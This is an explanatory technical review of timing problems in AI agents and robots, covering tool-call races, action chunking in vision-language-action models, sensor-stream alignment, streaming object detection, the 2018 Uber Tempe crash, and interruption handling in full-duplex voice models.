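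The same race occurs between tool calls. An assistant might find a free hour in a calendar with one call, only for a colleague to take that hour before the assistant books it with the next call. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this with GPT-4o in *Mind the Gap*. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 office, banking, travel and chat tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relies on something read by an earlier call still being true.

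They tried three remedies:

- A model rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of plans open to the race from 55 to 53.
- A monitor watches for risky pairs of calls. GPT-4o lists these pairs in advance, using only the descriptions of the tools. The monitor caught 25% of the risky sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
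- A fused tool replaces a risky pair of calls with one call that does both. The model no longer has to read the first result before the second step begins.

With all three in place, the share of runs with a flaw fell from 12% to 8%, and the average time between check and use fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The drop in flawed runs is weak evidence, since it amounts to about three runs on 66 tasks. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the 55 risky plans, which are 83% of the tasks. The numbers would fit if the 12% counted only what the monitor caught, because 14% of 55 plans is about 8 tasks, or 12% of 66. In that case, most of the races went unnoticed both before and after.

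The shorter gap is the more useful result, but it applies only to pairs on the monitor's list. A fused tool also leaves the model no chance to think between the two steps, which is fine for "book the first free hour" but not when the model has to read the calendar and judge which meeting can move.

The page can still change within 0.08 seconds. To rule this out completely, the service that carries out the action must check the condition itself. Stockbrokers already offer this as a limit order, which buys a share only at or below a price the customer has set. If a ticket seller accepted "buy at no more than 600 dollars", a purchase at 700 dollars would fail, however long the agent took to decide.

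Most web pages have no such option, so Jiang and colleagues suggest building one into the browser. The agent would send its click with a condition, such as the button's identity and position, and the browser would click only if the condition still held. Alternatively, the browser could briefly freeze the part of the page around the target. However, the browser would check only what the condition includes, so if the agent lists the button but leaves out the price, the browser will still buy the ticket for 700 dollars.

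## How do robots keep moving while a large model computes?

Unlike a browser, which could freeze part of a page around a click, a robot can't pause its surroundings while its model computes. Many robots now get their movements from vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images, a written instruction such as "fold the towel" and usually the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, and produces movements for the arms and grippers. VLAs can have billions of parameters and often need tens or hundreds of milliseconds per computation, while the robots in these experiments need a new action every 20 to 100 milliseconds.

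Most VLAs produce a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, in one computation, so the robot has actions to run while the model computes the next chunk. The robot usually runs only part of a chunk before it switches to a newer one. Running more of each chunk makes the robot slower to respond to new images, but running less makes it switch more often, and each switch can cause a jerk.

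### Making a chunk from noise

Many VLAs produce their chunks by flow matching, which gradually turns random numbers into a movement. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give the update rule as

A ← A + (1/n) · v(A, o, τ)

Here A is the whole chunk, o is the observation, and n is the number of refinement steps, often five. τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished chunk. The neural network v predicts the direction in which the chunk should change. During training, the network is given recorded movements mixed with noise and learns the direction that leads back to the recording.

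Suppose one number in the chunk starts at 4 and the right value is 1. If the network predicts the direction −3 at each of five steps, the number goes to 3.4, 2.8, 2.2, 1.6 and finally 1. A real network recalculates the direction at each step for all the numbers in the chunk together.

The starting noise determines which of several valid movements the model produces. If some human demonstrators reached over an obstacle and others reached under it, some starting noise leads to a path over and some to a path under. This causes a problem when the robot has to join two chunks.

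### What waiting costs

The inference delay d is the computing time δ divided by the length Δt of a controller step, rounded down:

d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋

With 20-millisecond steps and 100 milliseconds of computing, d is 5. If the robot runs 25 actions from each chunk and then waits for the next one, it stands still for 5 steps in every 30. If d rises to 15, it stands still for 15 steps in every 40.

Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) explains that the robotics company's earlier models paused between chunks of actions so that the robot started each one from rest and didn't have to change plans in motion. But the pauses slowed the robot down and put it in situations that weren't in its training data, because the human demonstrators didn't stop every half-second.

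A faster computer shortens the pauses but doesn't always remove them. Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5 took 76 milliseconds on a high-end consumer graphics card. In *VLASH*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reduced this to 32 milliseconds on the same type of card, with a single camera image and heavily optimized software, but that is still longer than one step. Running the model on another machine adds network delay. Physical Intelligence measured a total of 139 milliseconds for a mobile robot with a wired connection, including 97 for the model.

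*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimated delays for a similar model, π0, at 50 steps per second. They range from d = 0 on a local data-centre chip to d = 13 on a slow cloud server that the robot reaches over 4G.

### Why computing in the background isn't enough

The obvious remedy is to start the next computation while the robot is still moving. Suppose the program takes a picture at step 25 and d is 5. The new chunk has 50 actions, for steps 25 to 74, but it arrives at step 30. Its first five actions are for steps that have already passed, so the program has to skip them and begin with the sixth.

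*FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared skipping outdated actions with running them, using LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. With a delay of 5 steps, the model π0.5 succeeded in 89.5% of attempts when the program skipped the outdated actions and 46.9% when it ran them. With a delay of 20 steps, it succeeded in 68.3% and 2.5%, respectively.

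Skipping the actions that came due while the model was computing fixes the timing, but the robot then relies on actions that the model planned further ahead. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives the example of a robot that runs 8 actions from each chunk of 12. With no delay, it runs the first 8. With a delay of 4 steps, it runs the last 8, including four that it would otherwise have replaced with newer ones.

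The two chunks may also follow incompatible plans. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it under. By the time the new chunk arrives, the arm is already moving up, so switching makes it jerk downwards. Averaging the two plans would reduce the jerk but could send the arm into the obstacle. On a real robot with 100 milliseconds of extra delay, averaging made the arms shake so violently that the robot's protective stop shut them down.

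### Freezing the actions that will run anyway

Black and colleagues' remedy is real-time chunking. The program already knows which actions the robot will run during the computation, so it makes the model plan a chunk that begins with them. With chunks of 50 actions, a new computation every 25 steps and a delay of 5, it works like this:

1. At step 25, the program takes a new picture. It estimates the delay as the longest of the last ten.
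2. It freezes the old chunk's actions for steps 25 to 29, because the robot will run them whatever the model computes.
3. The model refines a new chunk from noise. At each refinement step, the program compares the chunk with the old one and pushes it towards agreement.
4. At step 30, the robot switches to the sixth action of the new chunk.

The old chunk also has actions for steps 30 to 49, which the robot hasn't committed to. The program uses them as a weaker guide so that the new chunk follows the same overall plan. Frozen actions have a weight of 1. For these later actions, the weight in this example falls from 0.88 at step 30 to 0.17 at step 40 and almost zero at step 49. The actions for steps 50 to 74 are entirely new.

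This method resembles inpainting, in which an image model fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. It needs no retraining, but at every refinement step the program must work backwards through the network to find how to bring the new chunk closer to the old one. This raised the computing time of π0.5 from 76 to 97 milliseconds, adding about one step of delay.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding shirts. They compared it with making the robot wait for the model, both under the normal delay and with 100 or 200 milliseconds added. They measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken. Throughput fell steadily as the delay grew when the robot waited, but did not fall with real-time chunking.

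Avoiding the pauses explains only part of this advantage. When Black and colleagues didn't count the pauses in the waiting robot's time, the robot using real-time chunking still finished the tasks sooner, apparently because it made fewer mistakes. The method was especially useful for lighting the candle, where the robot couldn't try again after a failure.

In these tasks, however, almost nothing moves unless the robot moves it. The frozen actions come from an older picture, and the robot runs them even if someone takes the matchbox away. The rest of the new chunk is based on a picture that is d steps old when the chunk takes over, and the program also pulls these actions towards the old plan. This keeps the movement smooth but is a disadvantage if the old plan has become wrong.

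### Learning to continue a movement

*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) moves the extra work into training. For each recorded movement, the training program picks a random delay d, gives the model the first d actions without noise, and trains it to produce only the rest. When the robot runs, the model receives the actions the robot has already committed to in those first places and continues from them without corrections during refinement.

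On a real robot, the whole cycle took 108 milliseconds with the trained version and 135 with the original. Both versions did about equally well at building cardboard boxes and making espresso, and both were faster than having the robot wait for the model. In simulation, the trained version was better at delays of two steps or more and very slightly worse at shorter ones.

The developer has to retrain the model and choose a range of delays in advance. The models for the espresso and box tasks were trained with delays of up to 10 steps, or 200 milliseconds. The trained version also ignores the old chunk's later actions, which the original version uses as a weak guide. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) adds this guide to training.

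The trained version can also learn to copy the given actions and pay less attention to the camera, because consecutive actions are usually similar. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Xiaomi Robotics, 2026) describes this problem in a robot that folded towels. The robot sometimes picked up several layers of a towel at once, so flinging the towel didn't flatten it. It kept repeating the same fling instead of letting go and gripping again.

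Xiaomi's model has 4.7 billion parameters and takes 80 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions, or about two steps at 30 steps per second. To stop the model from copying the actions it is given from the previous chunk, the researchers allowed only the actions just after the handover to depend on them. Later actions have to rely on the images and the instruction. The researchers also gave more weight in training to examples where the model's predictions were far off.

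With these changes, the robot folded 1.2 towels per minute. The standard trained version and a version that waited each folded about 1, so the standard method saved no time overall in this test. In a second task, taking apart Lego structures and sorting the bricks, Xiaomi's method was the fastest, but the waiting robots sorted slightly more bricks correctly. Xiaomi Robotics attributes this to slower reactions in the robots that computed in the background, which gripped less precisely and sometimes sent bricks flying out of the workspace.

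In training, the given actions come from a human demonstration and fit the picture, but in use they come from the model's previous chunk, which was based on an older picture. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this mismatch with a method called REMAC, which gradually replaces the recorded actions with the model's own predictions during training.

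### Predicting where the robot will be

Both versions of real-time chunking join the new movement to the old one. But *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), which classifies these methods, notes that neither explicitly accounts for how the robot's state changes while the model computes. Tang and colleagues' method, VLASH, accounts for this change by giving the model the state the robot will be in when the new chunk takes over.

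Suppose a gripper is 10 centimetres above a table, and two actions that each lower it by 1 centimetre will run while the model computes. The program gives the model a height of 8 centimetres, so the model plans from where the gripper will be when the new actions start. This method uses the same information as an augmented state, but the program calculates the effect of the pending actions instead of giving the model a list of them.

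Tang and colleagues found that existing VLAs rely too little on the robot's state for this to work without further training. They therefore trained the model on examples that pair one picture with states and actions from several later moments. Since the picture stays the same while the correct actions change, the model has to learn to use the state.

VLASH adds no computing time while the robot runs, but it requires that the robot's future state be predictable from its commands. The prediction is simple if each action is a change in position, but only approximate if actions set speeds or forces. The predicted state covers only the robot. The camera image is still old, so the model has no estimate of where a ball or a person will be when the new actions start.

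Tang and colleagues tested VLASH with π0.5 in two fast games. In table tennis, the robot had to return a human player's serve. In whack-a-mole, it had to hit targets that lit up at random.

| Method | Serves returned | Average whack-a-mole score |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 of 20 | 3.2 |
| Switching without adjustment | 0 of 20 | 8.6 |
| Real-time chunking | 0 of 20 | 11.0 |
| VLASH | 11 of 20 | 28.8 |

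VLASH did better than switching without adjustment because of its state prediction and training. A shorter delay can't explain the difference, since switching without adjustment uses the same model and adds no computation. VLASH can hit a ball without forecasting its motion partly because the ball doesn't travel far during a delay of a few hundredths of a second. The training examples also pair each picture with the movement a demonstrator made slightly later, so the model may have learned to allow for a ball's usual flight, though it couldn't learn to allow for unexpected motion.

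### Correcting each action with a new picture

In the methods so far, the robot can't use any new information until the next chunk arrives. A2C2, which Agouzoul includes in his comparison, adds a small network that runs at every controller step. It receives the latest picture, the planned action, the action's place in the chunk and some of the large model's internal results. It then outputs a correction:

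action to run = planned action + correction

This lets the robot respond to a change that it didn't cause. If a cup slides left, the small network can shift the hand left within a step or two, while the large model is still working from an old picture. The small network doesn't make a new plan, though, and it has much less capacity than the large model. In Agouzoul's LIBERO tests, it had 32 million parameters, compared with about 605 million for the VLA.

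Each correction took about 7 milliseconds, which fits within a 20-millisecond step. But a chunk of 50 actions needs 50 corrections, which raised total computation by 75%. A developer also has to train the small network separately, although the large model does not need to change.

Several newer systems also give the robot fresh information between the large model's computations. *RAVEL* (2026) and *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) feed current images to the part of the model that generates actions. That part combines them with older results from the slower part. *SAVE-WAM* (2026) corrects outdated actions before the robot runs them, so the robot can use longer action chunks and call the large model less often.

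### The same tests for four methods

Researchers had tested these methods with different models and tasks, so Agouzoul ran four of them in the same software. One set of tests used Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator with tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing. The other ran SmolVLA, a small VLA, on 40 LIBERO tasks with ten attempts at each. The table shows approximate success rates on LIBERO and the time to compute a chunk on an older graphics card.

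| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching without adjustment | 61% | 10–12% | 405 ms |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% | 470 ms |
| Trained real-time chunking (delays up to 8) | 60% | 25% | 403 ms |
| VLASH (delays up to 16) | 57–61% | 56% | Not measured |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% | 412 ms |

A delay of 20 steps is realistic for this hardware, since 405 milliseconds is just over 20 steps at 50 steps per second. A2C2 had the highest success rate at every tested delay from 4 steps upwards. It also did best on Kinetix at nearly all delays. With chunks of 16 actions and a delay of 8 steps, it solved more than 90% of the tasks, while switching without adjustment solved fewer than 40%. Objects in Kinetix keep moving while the model computes, so these results are good evidence that fresh observations help.

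The other methods were less consistent. Trained real-time chunking held up well on Kinetix, even at longer delays than it was trained for, but its success rate fell by more than half on LIBERO. Agouzoul suspects LIBERO's longer chunks are part of the reason. Training VLASH for longer delays helped at those delays but lowered its success rate at short delays on Kinetix by nearly 10 percentage points.

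VLASH's LIBERO result is an upper bound because Agouzoul gave the model the true future state, which a real robot wouldn't have. The future state in LIBERO can't be calculated by adding up the actions, so Agouzoul followed the VLASH researchers' own software in supplying it.

The reported settings for the LIBERO comparison also conflict. Those for real-time chunking list 10 actions per chunk, but Agouzoul says the LIBERO tests ran all 50. Real-time chunking can't work if the robot runs all 50, because the old chunk then has no actions left to run during the computation. If it did get a new plan every 10 steps, that could explain its lead at zero delay, where there are no actions to freeze.

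Agouzoul's results for switching without adjustment also differ greatly from those of Jiang, Zou and colleagues, who used SmolVLA on LIBERO too. At a delay of 20, their success rate was still 56%, compared with Agouzoul's 10 to 12%. The likely reason is that Jiang, Zou and colleagues skipped outdated actions, while Agouzoul describes running each chunk from its first action. When Jiang, Zou and colleagues did the same, their success rate fell to 0.7%. Some of the large gaps in the table may therefore come from how Agouzoul simulated the delay.

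### Predicting the picture as well

Jiang, Zou and colleagues also tested whether the old picture or the old robot state lowers the success rate more. They gave the models the true picture, the true state, or both from the moment of the handover, which is possible only in a simulator. At a delay of 20 steps, π0.5 succeeded in 95.8% of attempts with the true picture and the old state. With the true state and the old picture, it succeeded in at most 67.6%, about the same as with no correction. With both, it succeeded in 96.6%, as if there were no delay.

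SmolVLA needed both the true future picture and the true state, scoring 77.6% with both and only 16.4% with the picture alone. It has a separate input for the state, while π0.5 receives the state as text in its instructions and seems to make little use of it. Neither model had VLASH's training, so the test doesn't rule out that training could make the state more useful.

FutureRTC therefore predicts both. It is a small add-on that leaves the VLA unchanged:

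1. It adds up the actions that will run during the computation to predict the robot's state at the handover. A small network corrects the result, because robots don't follow commands exactly.
2. It takes the features that the VLA has extracted from the picture and moves those of the arm and gripper to where the actions will carry them.
3. It fills in what the moving arm will uncover, partly from the first picture of the task.
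4. The VLA plans from the predicted features and state. The robot runs the new chunk from its first action.

The table shows π0.5's success rates on LIBERO. Without a delay, it succeeded in 96.6% of attempts.

| Method | Delay of 5 steps | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching without adjustment | 89.5% | 82.7% | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Real-time chunking | 89.9% | 83.2% | 77.5% | 73.7% |
| Trained real-time chunking | 89.4% | 84.0% | 77.9% | 74.0% |
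| VLASH | 88.0% | 83.4% | 79.5% | 74.5% |
| REMAC | 90.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% | 73.9% |
| FutureRTC | 94.2% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 88.5% |

The first five rows show surprisingly similar results. Once the program skips outdated actions, making the chunks join smoothly improves the results little in this simulator, at least up to a delay of 15. FutureRTC does much better and adds only 3.6 milliseconds to π0.5's computing time. Jiang, Zou and colleagues didn't include A2C2, so the table doesn't show whether predicting the picture works better than correcting the actions with a new picture.

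They also tested FutureRTC on a real two-armed robot that stacked plates, folded a towel and hung up cups. The total delay was about 170 milliseconds, or 5 steps at 30 steps per second, and they repeated the tasks with another 150 milliseconds added. FutureRTC succeeded more often and needed fewer steps than real-time chunking and VLASH on all three tasks, with 20 trials per task.

The method suits these tasks because the robot causes most of the change in the picture. It can use its commands to predict where its own arm will be, but not where a person's hand will go. Jiang, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the method may struggle in scenes where people or other machines move independently.

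### A conveyor belt

*World Action Models in Real Time* (Motubrain Team, 2026) tested six methods on a real robot with a moving target. The robot used a world action model, which is slow because it predicts future video along with the robot's actions. The delay was typically 8 steps of 100 milliseconds each, a third of the 24-action chunk.

The robot had to pick five objects off a moving conveyor belt, put a block into a slot, and put food into a microwave. The table gives the average score out of 100 over five trials for five of the methods.

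| Method | Conveyor belt | Block into slot | Food into microwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 20 | 72.5 | 96 |
| Switching without adjustment | 20 | 40 | 44 |
| Averaging finished chunks | 40 | 37.5 | 80 |
| Blending chunks during refinement | 80 | 27.5 | 80 |
| Trained real-time chunking | 96 | 70 | 96 |

Waiting works well when the objects stay still. On the microwave task, it was as successful as trained real-time chunking but slower, taking 85 seconds compared with 69. It failed on the conveyor belt because the objects kept moving while the robot waited. Blending produced smooth movements that were good enough for the belt but too imprecise for the slot.

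The original version of real-time chunking scored only 30 on the conveyor belt. According to the Motubrain Team, it made the delay longer and didn't keep the start of the new chunk close enough to the frozen actions, so the arm still jumped when it switched to the new chunk. Physical Intelligence's robot had coped with a delay that was a similar share of its chunk, so the delay alone doesn't explain the failure. But the models, robots and tasks all differed, and five trials are too few to establish the cause.

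The program also has to estimate the delay correctly. If the computation takes longer than expected, the robot switches to an action that doesn't match its position, and the arm jumps. If the computation finishes early, the effect is usually mild, so real-time chunking plans for the longest recent delay. The Motubrain Team used the median, so up to half of the delays may have been longer than the estimate.

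### How long before the robot responds to a surprise?

Suppose an object moves just after the camera has taken a picture. With 20-millisecond steps and a delay of 5, the longest time before the robot can respond depends mainly on how soon the program uses another picture:

| How the robot runs | Longest time to respond |
|---|---|
| Waits for each chunk and runs 25 actions | 35 steps (700 ms) |
| Computes in the background, starting every 25 steps | 30 steps (600 ms) |
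| Computes in the background without a break | 10 steps (200 ms) |
| Corrects every action | About 2 steps (40 ms) |

If something unexpected happens while a waiting robot is computing, the robot has to finish that computation, run 25 actions and compute again before it can respond. Computing in the background saves only 5 steps if new computations start just as rarely, and on Black and colleagues' real robot they started about every 25 steps. Such a robot moves smoothly but responds to a surprise almost as slowly as one that waits.

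Tang and colleagues report that a robot using VLASH and computing without a break responds up to 11.8 times as fast as one that waits and runs 25 actions per chunk. A robot that switched chunks without adjustment would respond just as fast, though it might respond badly.

Computing continuously uses far more computing power and makes the robot switch between action chunks much more often. *React When You Need To* (2026) points out that existing methods compute either continuously or at a fixed rate, regardless of what is happening in the scene. It proposes starting a new computation when the scene changes.

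A faster response doesn't help if the method keeps following the old plan. The Motubrain Team describes an obstacle that suddenly appears in the arm's path. The new action chunk should turn away sharply, but real-time chunking requires it to begin with the old actions, and blending pulls it back towards the old path. The team concludes that none of the methods it tested can handle such an abrupt change.

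## How should an agent use sensor and speech streams that arrive at different rates?

A robot might have a camera that takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, joint sensors that report every 2 milliseconds, and a language model that takes 3 seconds to produce each plan. Whenever the robot acts, its "current observation" combines readings of different ages. The newest picture can be up to 33 milliseconds old and the joint angles up to 2 milliseconds old. If the planner restarts as soon as it finishes, the latest plan is based on a picture that is between 3 and 6 seconds old.

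An object moving at 1 metre per second covers 1 millimetre per millisecond, so a picture that is 33 milliseconds old can misplace it by 33 millimetres, enough for a gripper to miss a cup's handle. Coordinates in a plan based on data 3 to 6 seconds old would be wrong by 3 to 6 metres. The planner is therefore more useful if it names the object, as in "pick up the red cup", and lets faster parts of the system locate it.

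### Newest, aligned or predicted readings

Taking the newest reading from each sensor is the simplest rule, but it can combine readings that were never true at the same time. Suppose the camera is on the robot's wrist, and the hand moves at 1 metre per second past a stationary cup. The picture shows how far the cup was from the hand when the camera took it. If the program adds that distance to the hand's current position, it misplaces the cup by up to 33 millimetres.

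Aligning the streams by timestamp fixes this. The program looks up the joint reading closest in time to the picture. With a reading every 2 milliseconds, the nearest is at most 1 millisecond away. But the picture is still old, so alignment doesn't help if the cup itself is moving.

The program can also predict what every reading will be at a single moment, usually when the next action will take effect. For a moving object, it estimates the speed from the last two pictures and shifts the object's predicted position forward by the distance it would travel by then.

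| Method | Largest error, object moving and hand still | Largest error, object still and hand moving |
|---|---|---|
| Newest reading from each sensor | 33 mm | 33 mm |
| Aligned by timestamp | 33 mm | 1 mm |
| Predicted to one moment | About 0 if the speed is steady | About 1 mm |

Prediction is inaccurate when the object's motion changes. If the object stops just after the picture, the prediction is 33 millimetres too far ahead. If it reverses, the error is 66 millimetres, twice as large as with no prediction. Prediction also magnifies noise. Predicting one step ahead means doubling the newest position and subtracting the previous one, so an error of 1 millimetre in each picture can become an error of 3 millimetres.

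The timestamps have to record when the sensor took the reading, not when the reading reached the program. If a picture takes 20 milliseconds to arrive and the program stamps it on arrival, this adds 20 millimetres of error to the estimated position of an object moving at 1 metre per second.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* aligns all inputs to a common timeline of 30 ticks per second, using each sensor's nearest measurement to each tick. This is meant to give the model inputs like those in its training data.

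### Explicit rules for choosing a reading

In much robot software, each part uses whatever message is in its queue when it runs, so the ages of the messages it combines depend on how the computer happened to schedule the work. *Retriever* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming framework that replaces this with explicit rules. It defines a stream as a set of timestamped values. It treats the environment as a function from a stream of actions to a stream of observations, and the agent as a function from observations to actions. Neither function waits for the other, and both are causal, which means that their output up to time t depends only on their input up to time t.

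A developer builds the agent from parts that each have their own clock, and gives every connection a rule for choosing among past readings. Suppose a stream delivers the value 1 at 0.10 seconds, 4 at 0.20, 9 at 0.35 and 16 at 0.60, and the receiving part runs at 0.50 seconds:

- "Latest" selects 9.
- A window of 0.30 seconds selects 4 and 9.
- A window of 0.45 seconds selects 1, 4 and 9.
- "Latest" with an age limit of 0.1 seconds selects nothing, because the 9 is already 0.15 seconds old. The developer decides in advance whether the program then reports a missing value or switches to a safe fallback.

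These rules let a developer replay a recorded run exactly, as long as the log includes the timing and any random model outputs. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a simulated bouncing ball. All 100 runs with Retriever produced the same sequence of events, while a program that handled messages in order of arrival produced different sequences when the researchers added random scheduling delays.

Replay makes timing errors easier to find but doesn't reduce them. The main camera connections in the researchers' robot use "Latest" with an age limit, so the model can still receive a picture and a robot state from different moments.

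That robot has two arms, cameras that take 30 readings per second, and joint sensors that take 60. The model π0.5 produces an action chunk about twice a second, and a controller executes the chunk at 200 steps per second. A separate planner proposes up to five skills while the robot is still carrying out an earlier one. In one task, the robot had to search four closed drawers for a spice and season food with it. In the other, it had to take objects out of a soft shopping bag. The table shows the average share of each task that the robot completed.

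| Version | Spice search | Bag |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73% | 100% |
| Plans one skill at a time | 63% | 93% |
| No memory of earlier findings | 20% | 66% |
| No replanning | 15% | 47% |
| No prediction of a skill's progress | 12.5% | 25% |
| π0.5 alone | 0% | 41% |

The table shows the value of planning, memory and monitoring. It isn't evidence for the rules about readings, because every version built with Retriever kept those rules. The second row comes closest to testing timing, since a robot that plans one skill at a time often has to wait for the planner between skills. Planning this way raised the projected time from 56 to 65 seconds for the spice task, but only from 36 to 37 seconds for the bag task.

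### Scoring a detector when its answer is ready

Object detectors, which draw boxes around things in a picture, also produce old information. The usual test misses this because it compares the boxes with the picture the detector received, however long the detector took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) instead compares the true positions at each moment with the latest answer the detector had finished by then. If the detector is slow, its answer for frame 1 may still be the latest at frame 3.

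The experiment used street videos with 30 frames per second and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding the right objects and placing boxes around them accurately. The score fell from 38.0 in the usual test to 6.2 in the new one. Better scheduling, tracking and forecasting raised it to 17.8. Simulating an unlimited number of graphics chips raised it only to 20.3, because extra chips don't shorten a single computation.

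Li and colleagues also found that a detector sometimes does better by waiting for a new frame. Suppose a frame arrives every 100 milliseconds and the detector takes 160 milliseconds to process one. When it finishes the first frame, the newest one available is already 60 milliseconds old. If the detector starts on that frame at once, the frame will be 220 milliseconds old when it finishes. If it waits 40 milliseconds for the next frame, that frame will be only 160 milliseconds old when it finishes. Over a long run, the frame behind the latest result is 260 milliseconds old on average with waiting and 280 without.

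Later detectors learned to predict where objects would be next. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) introduced StreamYOLO, which does this from the current and previous frames. According to *4DSegStreamer* (2025), some later systems use the measured delay to choose how far ahead to predict. *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) applies the same scoring to tracking in huge drone images, which take seconds per frame to process.

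Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026) compared simple and learned prediction in *Bend the Clock*. They used event cameras, which report brightness changes at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. The table gives average precision for the RVT detector, with and without corrections, and for their own detector, trained to predict positions 33 milliseconds ahead.

| Method | Road users | Drones | Birds and insects |
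|---|---|---|---|
| RVT, scored with no delay | 47.4 | 46.8 | 38.4 |
| RVT, scored 33 ms later | 43.2 | 26.9 | 1.9 |
| RVT, assuming constant speed | 44.7 | 39.8 | 4.0 |
| RVT, with a filter that smooths out noise | 45.6 | 40.0 | 7.9 |
| Trained to predict ahead | 46.2 | 45.0 | 21.0 |

The same 33-millisecond delay lowered the detection score only slightly on the road but wiped out nearly all of it with insects, which are tiny and can move by a large part of their own size in that time. Learned prediction also depends on the speeds in the training data. When Sen and colleagues sped up the drone recordings fourfold, their detector's score fell from 44.9 to 5.6. After training on a mixture of speeds, it scored 23.2 at the highest speed.

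### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the driving software computed in the last seconds before the crash. The table condenses the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

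| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
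| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It couldn't infer movement from a single position, so it went back to predicting that she was standing still, although the sensors had been tracking her the whole time.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software didn't alert the operator. After the pause, it was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car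 hit the pedestrian at about 63 km/h.

The car first detected the pedestrian from about 107 metres away and could have stopped in about 28 metres even at the software's braking limit, so slow sensors didn't cause the crash. The software took another 4.4 seconds to recognize the danger, partly because it discarded her earlier positions. It also had no rule for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and even when it kept the same classification for a while, it predicted that she would move along the lane instead of across it. Uber later corrected both faults. In its simulation, the new software braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash, but the simulation doesn't show how much each correction contributed.

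The one-second pause probably mattered less on its own, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from NTSB's figures suggests that with this limit and no pause, the car would still have hit her at 50 to 55 km/h. Full braking from the first instant would have stopped the car in about 21 of the remaining 22 metres. The pause and the braking limits together therefore removed most of the remaining chance to save her.

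Other causes of the crash had little to do with software timing. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a personal phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety management, the state's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking system to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations with that system on.

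### Listening while speaking

Speech also arrives whether or not the agent is ready for it. A voice assistant has to handle a user who pauses, says "mm-hm" or interrupts, as well as tool results that arrive in mid-sentence. A turn-based assistant waits for silence, transcribes what the user said, writes an answer and reads it aloud. He, Xu and colleagues (2026) built one for comparison in *InteractionBench*. It waits for half a second of silence, so it can mistake a pause for the end of a request. This assistant scored best of seven systems on spoken tasks but second-worst on timing.

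A full-duplex model keeps listening while it speaks, and repeatedly chooses between speech and silence as new sound comes in. Many models learn to make this choice only from recorded conversations. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that others have special output markers. BayLing-Duplex has one marker for silence and one for speaking, and Raon-SpeechChat has another for a brief "mm-hm".

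Early tests mostly measured whether the model took its turn. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), Full-Duplex-Bench counts how often a model takes over the conversation. The model should do so when the user finishes or interrupts, but not when the user pauses or when a brief "mm-hm" from the model would be enough. A later version tests how the model reacts to other voices while it is speaking, including an "mm-hm" from the user and background speech. *FD-Bench* (Peng, Chao and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models with 1,200 interruptions, and all three failed to respond to some of them.

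By late 2026, stopping for interruptions was no longer the main difficulty. Dong and colleagues tested ten models in live conversations. The table shows how often six of them stopped when interrupted, how long they took to stop, and how often they kept talking when the user's remark didn't call for a stop.

| Model | Stopped when interrupted | Time to stop | Kept talking when appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
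| Moshi | 98% | 0.96 s | 47% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 100% | 1.61 s | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 100% | 1.74 s | 70% |
| Grok Voice | 100% | 2.37 s | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 100% | 2.41 s | 73% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 95% | 5.20 s | 92% |

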